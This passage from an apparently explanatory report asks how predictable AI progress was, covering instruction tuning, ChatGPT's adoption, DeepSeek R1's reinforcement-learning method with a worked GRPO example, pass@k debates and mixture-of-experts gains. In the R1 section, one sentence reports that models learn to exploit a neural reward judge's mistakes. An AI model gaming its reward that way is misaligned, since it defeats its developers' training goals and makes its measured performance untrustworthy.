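The hypothesis is harder to defend for tasks that need several steps of reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or questions that require combining several facts. The task-specific models did much better. Fine-tuning can therefore do more than teach a model the style of an assistant. However, the mathematics examples might have brought out a method that the base model had already learned, so the experiment doesn't prove that the skill was new.

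More recent models can do very badly without tuning. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tests literary and linguistic analysis, and human graders gave the base versions of Ministral 3 14B and DeepSeek V3 2.5% and 2.7% of the available points. The tuned versions scored far higher. But the base models also had different prompts and output limits, and scores this low look more like a failure to answer properly than a lack of knowledge.

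The evidence suggests that the tuning of 2022 brought out abilities the models already had. InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about programs, although both made up a tiny part of its tuning data. It very likely learned French and programming in pre-training. But tuning didn't bring out everything the models could do. OpenAI warned in its launch post that ChatGPT might say it didn't know an answer, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded.

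Still, a model that answers a question half the time is much less useful than one that answers it nearly every time, even if both have the same knowledge. The case that training adds new skills is stronger for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which became important later.

### Tuning could hurt small models

In 2021, researchers at Google had found that the benefit of tuning can depend on a model's size. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) made a model called FLAN by fine-tuning a 137-billion-parameter base model on more than 60 public datasets rewritten as instructions. To see whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general, they tested it only on kinds of task that they had left out of the tuning. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt.

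They then repeated the experiment with models of five sizes. Tuning substantially improved the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on unfamiliar tasks, but made those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters worse. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that learning roughly 40 tasks may have used up the smaller models' capacity, while the larger ones had room to learn how to follow instructions as well.

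A laboratory that tried this method only on models of up to 8 billion parameters would have concluded that it was harmful, when it helped larger models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was also easy to misjudge at small scale, though not to mistake for a disadvantage.

The threshold doesn't always hold, though. InstructGPT's training helped a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and Lin and colleagues studied useful tuned models with 7 billion. OpenAI's test prompts came from the same kind of source as its training prompts, and these are easier for a small model than an unfamiliar type of task. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, while the larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3 models of their size.

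FLAN also gained little where instructions were unnecessary. On seven tests of common sense and of working out what pronouns refer to, it beat its base model on only three. Most of the tests asked the model to finish a sentence, which it had already learned to do in pre-training.

### Converting the gains into compute

Davidson and colleagues conclude from their survey that some techniques applied after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, for less than 1% of the cost. Besides tuning, the survey covers better prompts, tools such as calculators and web browsers, programs that let a model work in several stages, and ways of choosing the best of many answers.

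The gains vary enormously from task to task, even for a single technique:

| Technique | Larger gain | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on a set of language tasks | About 2 on a test of physical common sense |
| Training to use tools | More than 20 on facts and mathematics | No significant gain on translation |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific texts | More than 67 on hard mathematics | About 5 on easier mathematics |

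Part of this variation comes from how the compute-equivalent gain is calculated. If a test score rises by b points with each tenfold increase in compute, and a technique adds d points, the gain is 10^(d/b). For a technique that adds 10 points, the gain is 10 if ten times the compute would also add 10 points, 1.8 if it would add 40, and 100,000 if it would add 2. A huge gain can therefore mean that the technique is very good or that extra compute hardly helps with the task.

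Following instructions is a task of the second kind. A larger base model is better at continuing web pages, but the extra size does little to make it treat a request as something to carry out. As a result, the gain from almost any successful tuning looks enormous when expressed as an equivalent increase in compute.

The survey's estimated gain of more than 3,900 for InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions also comes from multiplying two estimates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning on demonstrations helped more than making the model 30 times larger, and that reinforcement learning then helped more than making it another 130 times larger. The product, 3,900, is far beyond the range of model sizes that OpenAI compared. A footnote to the estimate instead multiplies 4 by 130 to get 520. Davidson and colleagues warn that the figure is too optimistic in any case, because it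 is based on human preference, which reinforcement learning was meant to increase. On three benchmarks for truthfulness and summarization, they found a gain of more than 130.

Fine-tuning doesn't always take so little compute, either. Fine-tuning on the scientific texts took about 10% of the compute for pre-training, while InstructGPT took 1.8% by OpenAI's figures. The survey gives good reason to expect large improvements on particular tasks from little additional compute after pre-training. But a model trained with 20 times the compute would probably be better at almost everything, and a gain of 20 on one benchmark doesn't imply such broad improvement.

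### Abilities, usefulness and adoption

Someone trying to predict ChatGPT could have meant three different things, and they were not equally difficult.

ChatGPT's abilities were the easiest to foresee. GPT-3 had shown in 2020 that a base model could perform many tasks with a good prompt, and larger models were getting better at them. A forecaster could have tested the newest base models with worked examples and formed a reasonable idea of what a tuned version would know. GPT-4's exam results suggest that this works well for multiple-choice questions. Predicting other skills after tuning requires more elaborate methods.

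By early 2022, its usefulness was also fairly predictable. RLHF had improved summaries by 2020, which gave some reason to expect it to help with other requests. The InstructGPT paper then measured the improvement on real customers' prompts in March 2022, more than eight months before ChatGPT. Anyone who read it could have expected people to like a tuned chatbot much more than GPT-3. Before those measurements, the size of the improvement would have been hard to predict. Loss and academic benchmarks gave little indication of it, and FLAN's results on small models wrongly suggested that tuning would not help.

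A little tuning seems to have mattered at least as much to users as the later step to a much stronger model. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of cases. In a later comparison, people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's in 70% of cases. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the prompts and judges were different.

Almost nobody foresaw how many people would use ChatGPT. OpenAI's employees knew what the model could do and had seen the research on its usefulness, yet the highest guess in their betting pool was too low by at least a factor of ten. Their one clue came from a small group of early testers. Fedus told The Verge (2024) that about 10% of them used the chatbot every day, and a colleague remembered two who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team recognized only later that this was a sign of lasting appeal.

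Technical trends couldn't have shown how many people would try a website like ChatGPT and tell their friends about it, because that depended on consumer behavior. ChatGPT was free and required no knowledge of prompts, whereas for most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI admitted users of its developer service from a waitlist.

OpenAI could probably have released a chatbot similar to ChatGPT some months earlier or later, since the base model had been ready since early 2022. John Schulman, who led the project, chose the November 30 launch date about two weeks beforehand, and the team canceled its Thanksgiving plans to finish in time.

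## Reasoning models: reinforcement learning on checkable problems

InstructGPT and ChatGPT learned from rewards based on people's preferences. The next large gain from post-training came from rewarding correct answers. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning in a long chain of thought before its final answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile in competitive programming. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for US high school students, its score would have placed it among the top 500 in the country.

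OpenAI explained the training only in outline. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a similar model called R1 in January 2025 and described its method in detail.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

Writing out the steps helps because a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token. To multiply 47 by 36 directly, it has to produce 1,692 almost at once. If it first writes that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, each step is easy and later tokens can use the earlier results.

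Developers had already used prompts and human-written examples to get models to write out reasoning steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that human examples may keep a model from finding better ways to reason. DeepSeek therefore trained V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone, and called the result R1-Zero. It instructed the model to write its reasoning before its answer. A program then checked mathematics answers against known solutions and ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge the answers because it had found that models learn to exploit such a network's mistakes.

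R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek returned to V3-Base and alternated between two kinds of training:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It collected about 600,000 reasoning examples from the resulting model, keeping only correct answers, and fine-tuned on these and about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks.
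4. It applied reinforcement learning again, this time adding learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

### One update with GRPO

DeepSeek did the reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes less compute than PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT. PPO normally needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead estimates this by averaging the rewards of several answers to the same question.

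Suppose we ask a model for the sum of the divisors of 28 and it writes four answers. One is 56, which is correct. The other three each leave out one divisor.

| Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 55 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 54 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 28 | 0 | −0.58 |

The advantage shows how much better an answer did than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean)/(standard deviation)

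Here the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73. If all four answers also earned the same reward for their format, it would cancel out. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to increase

J(θ) = E[(1/G)·Σ(min(ρ_i·A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_i) − β·D_i)]

- G is the number of answers in the group, the sum runs over those answers, and E is the average over questions.
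- ρ_i is the probability that the model now gives to answer i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer.
- The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1−ε and 1+ε, and the minimum removes any benefit from pushing a probability further than that in the rewarded direction.
- D_i is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, and β sets its weight.

Without the penalty, J starts at zero, because every ρ_i is 1 and the advantages add up to zero. If the update makes the correct answer 1.5 times as likely and each wrong answer 0.8 times as likely, J rises to (1.5 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.8 × 0.58)/4, or about 0.30. Every token of the correct answer becomes more likely, including those in useless steps. Over many questions, though, useful steps appear more often in correct answers, so they gain the most.

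DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to keep R1-Zero close to its base model. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek highlights an "aha moment" when the word "wait" suddenly became more common, going from occasional use between steps 4,000 and 7,000 to much more frequent use after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, which produced a jump in both length and accuracy. The longer limit may also explain part of the increase in "wait".

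### V3 and R1: two models from one base

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This gain exaggerates its advantage over existing chatbots, because it is measured from a base model, and base models are bad at answering questions. DeepSeek's V3 chatbot, which has the same base model and more conventional post-training, scored 39.2%. An earlier version of the R1 paper gave R1-Zero's final accuracy as 71.0%, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats that figure.

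| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science questions | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| C-SimpleQA, factual questions in Chinese | 68.0% | 66.4% | 63.7% |

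The largest gains came on problems like those used in the reinforcement learning. Software repair improved less, which DeepSeek attributes to slow tests that limited how much it could train on such tasks. The 2025 AIME took place after R1's training, so R1 can't have memorized its problems. R1 solved 75% of them, compared with 22% for V3.

V3 and R1 are the cleanest public comparison, but they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. R1 also had extra fine-tuning, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that V3 had already learned from the outputs of an earlier R1-type model. Because V3 was itself partly a product of reasoning training, the comparison probably understates the benefit of that training.

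V3-Base may also have learned from o1-style reasoning posted on the web. To check whether the method depends on this, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developer had tuned to follow instructions.

DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, including $202,000 for R1-Zero and $10,000 for creating fine-tuning data. It based this on 147,000 GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The $294,000 excludes earlier experiments on smaller models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the base model had cost about $6 million, so R1 added about 5%. This share is small, though larger than InstructGPT's 1.8%.

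On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 (90% confidence interval 128.6 to 135.6) and R1 at 139.7 (137.3 to 140.8). The best non-reasoning models had been improving by about 6 points a year, so the 6.6-point difference equals about 13 months of progress, although DeepSeek released the two models only 25 days apart. Taking opposite ends of the intervals gives a difference of 1.7 to 12.2 points, or about three months to two years of progress.

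V3 was slightly below the trend for the best non-reasoning models, so R1 was only nine or ten months ahead of that trend. In March 2025, DeepSeek released an updated V3 that scored 137.1, closing more than half of V3's gap with the original R1.

### Did reasoning models change the trend?

The full o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7 on the ECI, about 8 points above the non-reasoning trend and well over a year ahead of it. The first versions, released that September, were less clearly exceptional. o1-mini scored 136.6, within the range of up to 137.7 that the trend allowed for the next leading model. Epoch AI fitted this trend in 2026, using some models released after o1-mini, so a forecaster in September 2024 would have had even less evidence.

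For its April 2026 comparison of four measures, Epoch AI tested eight curves:

- a single straight line
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line that can bend once
- five curves for faster growth: logarithmically accelerating, quadratic, power-law, exponential and hyperbolic

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added the next observation and repeated the test. A flexible curve that matched past data therefore still scored badly if it predicted new models badly. Separate lines, which allow for both a one-off rise and faster growth afterward, did best on every measure except WeirdML. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

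Progress on the ECI may, however, have sped up before o1. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines, and the best fit put the bend at April 8, 2024, five months before o1-preview. The slope increased from about 8 to 15 points a year. The 90% interval for the date of the bend, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before o1. If this dating is right, something other than o1 must have started the acceleration.

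However, the method could explain the early date. Two connected lines can't represent a sudden rise, so the second line has to start early to reach the later, higher scores. In Epoch AI's later analysis, the reasoning trend starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning one in September 2024 and climbs about 8 points a year faster. The two trends cross in February 2024 when extended backward. A jump in September could therefore produce an apparent bend months earlier. METR's time horizon has its best-fitting bend in October 2024, which is consistent with reasoning models having caused the change.

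Developers may also have used reinforcement learning on programming problems before they released models with long chains of thought. Epoch AI says heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at answering time and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months. The trend data can't separate their effects.

A second objection is that the three measures that sped up lean heavily toward mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training. Progress on persuasive writing or running a business might have continued at the old rate without showing up in these results.

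### The gain in units of compute

To estimate the compute-equivalent gain, Epoch AI fitted S-shaped curves of benchmark score against pre-training compute within a family of models, then found the compute at which the curve reached each reasoning model's score. For o1 relative to its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, the gain on GPQA Diamond was about 9. Estimates across several tests and pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100, centered around 10. Training o1 probably took less than 20% more compute than training GPT-4o.

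Part of this gain comes from the longer answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, which let Epoch AI separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. The two contributed about equally, each by a factor of roughly three. But extended reasoning also used 10 to 20 times as many output tokens, and the extra compute needed for each answer offsets part of the compute saved in training.

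The factor of 10 is a rough estimate from a few pairs of models, and Epoch AI had to guess which models shared a base. It still suggests a gain as large as some estimates of the gain from the transformer. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks with suitable data. One task that barely benefited was guessing where a photograph was taken.

The new method also changed how developers divided their compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most models until then had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, so ranking the two by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

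### New abilities or better reliability?

A base model may solve a difficult problem in 1% of its attempts. Training that raises this rate to 90% makes the model far more useful, even though it could already solve the problem. To detect such hidden abilities, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% success rate has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

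*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yang Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems, using tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts.

For example, suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises the rate on A to 90% but lowers it to zero on B, because the model now always uses the approach that works on A.

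| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average success with 1 attempt | 16% | 45% |
| Average success with 256 attempts | almost 100% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues also found that base models could already generate the trained models' lines of reasoning. They concluded that this training makes existing abilities more reliable without extending them. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new patterns of reasoning.

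Large values of k can make a base model look more capable than it is. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. The finding about the reasoning itself is harder to explain by luck.

Still, a user rarely knows which of 256 answers is correct, and taking the most common one doesn't help if the right answer is rare. DeepSeek found that taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on the 2024 AIME only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer. Even if training o1 and R1 mostly brought out abilities the base models already had, no simple sampling method could have done the same.

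Researchers at Nvidia replied later in 2025 with *ProRL*, short for "prolonged reinforcement learning". They argued that earlier experiments were too short and used too narrow a range of tasks. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The starting model had already learned from R1's answers, so this wasn't a test of reinforcement learning on a plain base model. On some mathematics tests where the starting model already did well, the trained model's advantage at high k was small or absent.

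These results don't necessarily conflict. Training can narrow the range of solutions on familiar mathematics and still build a new skill on a puzzle that the model had hardly seen. The order of the problems may also matter, since GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group fails. Training on easier problems first can raise the success rate until the model solves some of the harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

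The answer to this dispute determines how much a forecaster can learn from the base model before training. If reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability, the base model's pass@k at a high k gives a rough ceiling for the trained model. Longer and broader training makes that ceiling less trustworthy.

### Predicting a training run from its early stages

Khatri and colleagues looked for a scaling law for reinforcement learning in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). A pass rate can't rise above 100%, and it often levels off well below that, so they used an S-shaped curve:

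R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the level it eventually approaches. C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In this invented example, both recipes start at 20% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point after 4,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 70% but needs 10,000 GPU-hours to get halfway.

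| GPU-hours | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 33% | 28% |
| 8,000 | 47% | 42% |
| 16,000 | 52% | 51% |
| 64,000 | 58% | 63% |

A laboratory that stopped at 8,000 hours and chose the recipe with the higher score would choose the wrong one. If it fitted a curve to the scores, it might notice that the second recipe was still improving quickly.

Khatri and colleagues left about the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because the earliest results didn't follow the curve well. Every 100 training steps, they measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems that the model hadn't trained on, with 16 attempts at each. In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and accurately predicted the second half.

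This forecast can be made only after a run has started, and it covers a factor of two in compute, while OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a factor of at least 1,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the same curve and a simpler one, in which the pass rate rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. Both were reliable up to twice the fitted compute for mathematics and for average scores, but less reliable for programming and planning. The pass rate usually levels off only late in training, often at more compute than a smaller laboratory can afford. Before then, the data may fit a low ceiling and a high one about equally well.

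The 1,000 test problems also came from the same source as the training problems. An accurate curve can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but it doesn't predict how the model will do on other kinds of tasks, which individual problems it will solve, or what a different method would achieve.

### Why the base model matters

GRPO needs some correct answers to learn from. If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of including a correct one. The chance is 15% if the success rate is 1%, and 81% if it is 10%. A stronger base model therefore gets more useful feedback from the same amount of training, and it has better lines of reasoning to reinforce.

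DeepSeek's experience fits this argument. It first tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful gains on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, they became repetitive but no more accurate. A pilot with about 30 billion parameters was promising, so DeepSeek scaled up to the 671-billion-parameter model. Khatri and colleagues likewise found that a larger model could match a smaller one's result with about a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

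A small model can still benefit from reinforcement learning, as Qwen2-Math-7B did. It had trained heavily on mathematics, so it probably solved enough problems at the start to learn from them. Small models can also acquire much of the skill by training on a larger model's outputs. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from R1's training pipeline scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% for the same base model after reinforcement learning.

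Forethought thinks the gains from this kind of training probably grow with scale but doesn't consider the evidence conclusive. No one has measured the training's compute-equivalent gain across a range of model sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer. Much of the value may come from improvement on tasks unlike those in training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that improvement. Differences in pre-training data would also make an experiment across model sizes hard to interpret.

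If the argument is right, a forecaster who tried reinforcement learning on the small models available in 2022 could have found little benefit and abandoned the idea. The same discovery would also have been less useful then.

### What was foreseeable before o1

Earlier results gave good reason to expect that longer reasoning would help. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google added worked solutions to the examples in a prompt. PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, improved from 18% to 57% on school mathematics problems, while small models gained nothing. The same year, a group led by Eric Zelikman fine-tuned a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning had led to a correct answer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* describes o1 as applying step-by-step reasoning both in training and when the model answers.

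Work on board games had also shown that extra computation at answering time could make up for less training. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained networks to play Hex and let them search ahead before each move. A network trained with a tenth of the compute could play equally well if it used about 15 times as much compute for search.

Jones's exchange rate would have been too optimistic for language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended reasoning used a similar multiple of tokens for a gain equivalent to only about three times the training compute. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes searching ahead more productive than it is for most questions. In August 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and UC Berkeley reported that with extra computation at answering time, a small language model could outperform one 14 times larger, but only on problems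 that the small model already solved some of the time.

A forecaster could therefore have expected an improvement, but would have struggled to estimate its size. The prompting results showed how much a chain of thought helped when the model had not been trained to produce one, but nobody outside the leading laboratories had published how far reinforcement learning could improve on that. A researcher with DeepSeek's budget could have found out by running a pilot like the 30-billion-parameter one. Forecasters could not have used public scaling laws to predict when a laboratory would make the method work or when it would release the result.

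Mathematics and programming were the obvious candidates for large gains, because a program can check the answers. Gains on other tasks were harder to predict. o1 scored only modestly on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer the rules from a few examples. Reasoning models did better on some visual tests and on open-ended idea generation, although neither seemed especially suited to the training. In 2025, when many reasoning models were already available, Epoch AI wrote that it was still hard to predict how much reasoning would help on a particular benchmark.

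## Architecture changes since the transformer

V3-Base, the transformer that DeepSeek turned into R1, uses only a small fraction of its 671 billion parameters for each token. This design, called mixture of experts (MoE), has the largest measured gain of any change to the transformer discussed here. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was large and grew with compute. Researchers disagree about how far the advantage of any later design also grows with compute.

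### How mixture of experts works

In an ordinary transformer layer, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. An MoE layer has many smaller networks, called experts, and each token uses a few of them:

1. A router multiplies the token's representation by a learned matrix, which gives a score for each expert.
2. The layer runs the highest-scoring experts, plus any shared experts that process every token.
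3. It adds their outputs together, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

An extra penalty during training discourages the router from sending most tokens to the same few experts.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Ling-mini-beta, a model whose MoE layers each have 384 ordinary experts and one shared expert. Each token uses the shared expert and 12 of the others. A token's representation has 2,048 numbers, and each expert has 384 internal units. If each expert has three matrices, as is common, it has 3 × 2,048 × 384, or about 2.36 million, parameters. The published totals fit this count if 19 of the model's 20 layers use experts and the other uses an ordinary feed-forward network.

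| Part of the model | Total parameters | Active for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 19 × 385 × 2.36 million = 17.26 billion | 19 × 13 × 2.36 million = 0.58 billion |
| Attention | 0.21 billion | 0.21 billion |
| Routers and ordinary feed-forward network | 0.05 billion | 0.05 billion |
| Sum | 17.5 billion | 0.84 billion |

Training therefore takes about as much compute per token as training an ordinary ("dense") model with 0.84 billion parameters. The chips still have to hold all 17.5 billion parameters in memory.

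### Estimates of the gain from 2 to 20

Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from mixture-of-experts (MoE) at no more than 2x and treated it as constant. They didn't measure it, because routing is hard to get right in very small models. They took the figure from earlier studies, most of which had found 2x or less. Forethought objects that two studies devoted to MoE found much larger gains that grow with compute.

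Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to measure the gain from mixture-of-experts, defined as how many times more compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss. The gain rose with compute and when each token used a smaller share of the experts. If about 3% of the experts are active and the experts are optimally sized, their fitted formula gives a gain of about 4.6 at 10^20 FLOPs and 7.2 at 10^22. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.26.

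They then tested the prediction by training Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The final losses differed by about 0.01, although the dense model used more than seven times as much compute. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a wide range of benchmarks and the dense model 44.0. The formula came from comparisons at no more than 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, so it had successfully forecast an architecture's gain at a larger scale. That success didn't extend to particular skills. Ling-mini-beta scored higher than the dense model on one programming test (51.8 to 35.4) but lower on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 to 48.0).

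The estimate of 20 at 10^20 FLOPs comes from *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024), which reports more than 100 experiments on models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters. The paper's fit implies a gain of more than 40 beyond 10^25 FLOPs. By the usual rule of thumb, even the largest MoE model in the experiments would have used slightly less than 10^20 FLOPs, so the estimate of more than 40 is an extrapolation across more than five orders of magnitude of compute.

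At 10^20 FLOPs, the two studies differ by a factor of more than four. Tian and colleagues point to three differences in method. The earlier study activated a smaller share of its experts (1/64 instead of 1/32), defined expert size differently, and used the same training settings for every compute budget instead of tuning them for each. The smaller share explains little, since putting 1/64 into Tian's formula raises the gain only from 4.6 to about 5.5. The training settings are a more likely cause. If they suited the dense models badly, those models would have needed more compute, which would exaggerate the gain from MoE. Nobody seems to have repeated the earlier experiments with better settings, but the estimate of 7 has been tested directly.

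*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's dense 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. MoE accounts for only part of the difference, because DeepSeek also changed the attention mechanism and used less precise arithmetic.

In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues predicted that dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts (MoE) models at around a trillion parameters. They had trained every model on 130 billion tokens, which left the largest MoE models badly undertrained. Krajewski and colleagues later found that MoE models need more text to do well, but also gain more from it. The part of the loss due to limited data falls as D^(−0.147) for MoE models and as D^(−0.127) for dense models, where D is the number of tokens. The 2022 prediction was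 reasonable for a fixed amount of text, but a developer with a larger budget would also use more text.

### When the best design changes with scale

Small tests can mislead in the opposite direction too. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten designs at several sizes, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on language tasks. These are some of the scores on SuperGLUE, a set of tests of language understanding:

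| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 56.9 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | 57.1 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Performer | 48.8 | 51.1 | 53.4 | 52.4 | – |
| ALBERT | – | 62.0 | 57.2 | 54.1 | – |

The Evolved Transformer, which was found by an automated search, did slightly better than the ordinary transformer at the two smallest sizes and worse at all the others. The Performer, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute, hardly improved with size. ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer, got worse as it grew. The ordinary transformer improved fastest with scale, although it wasn't the best design at every size.

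Loss didn't always reveal these problems. The Funnel Transformer shortens the text as it passes through the layers. Its XL version had the same loss as the Large transformer, 1.61, but scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE, compared with the Large transformer's 78.3. This is another exception to the finding that models with the same data and loss have about the same abilities, at least after fine-tuning.

Tay and colleagues gave every model the same number of training steps, whatever its size or design. Their largest MoE model did worse than a much smaller one, and they warn that they had scaled it up poorly. Later MoE studies suggest that the training recipe caused this result, since MoE's advantage grows when researchers adjust the data and settings. Tay and colleagues' main finding, that a comparison at one size doesn't establish which design is best at another, still holds. Researchers have since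 learned that a ranking can also change with the amount of training text and the tuning. Repeated layers, which worked badly in ALBERT, also look more promising with a different recipe.

### Looped and growing models

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, divided a transformer into opening layers, a core that can run several times, and closing layers. They tested three changes:

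- **A boundary operator.** Before each pass through the core, and again before the closing layers, the model rescales its current representation h to a standard size and adds back the output e of the opening layers: Norm(h) + α·e, where α is an adjustable weight.
- **Growth.** Training starts with two passes through the core and switches to four when it is between half and four fifths complete.
- **Separate weights.** Each pass gets its own copy of the core, which then trains separately, so the model no longer reuses the same layers.

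They tuned each design separately and trained a series of models from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. These are the compute-equivalent gains over an ordinary transformer:

| Design | 10^18 FLOPs | 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper ordinary transformer | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Operator and two separate cores | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Operator, growing from two to four separate cores | 1.30 | 1.55 |

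The improvement didn't come from looping itself. At 10^20 FLOPs, a growing model had a gain of 1.55 with separate weights for each pass and 1.36 with shared weights, and the penalty for sharing was about the same at every scale. Looping did help when data were scarce. With only 100 million unique tokens, repeated ten times, the best number of passes rose from about one to seven as compute increased, apparently because shared weights reduce overfitting.

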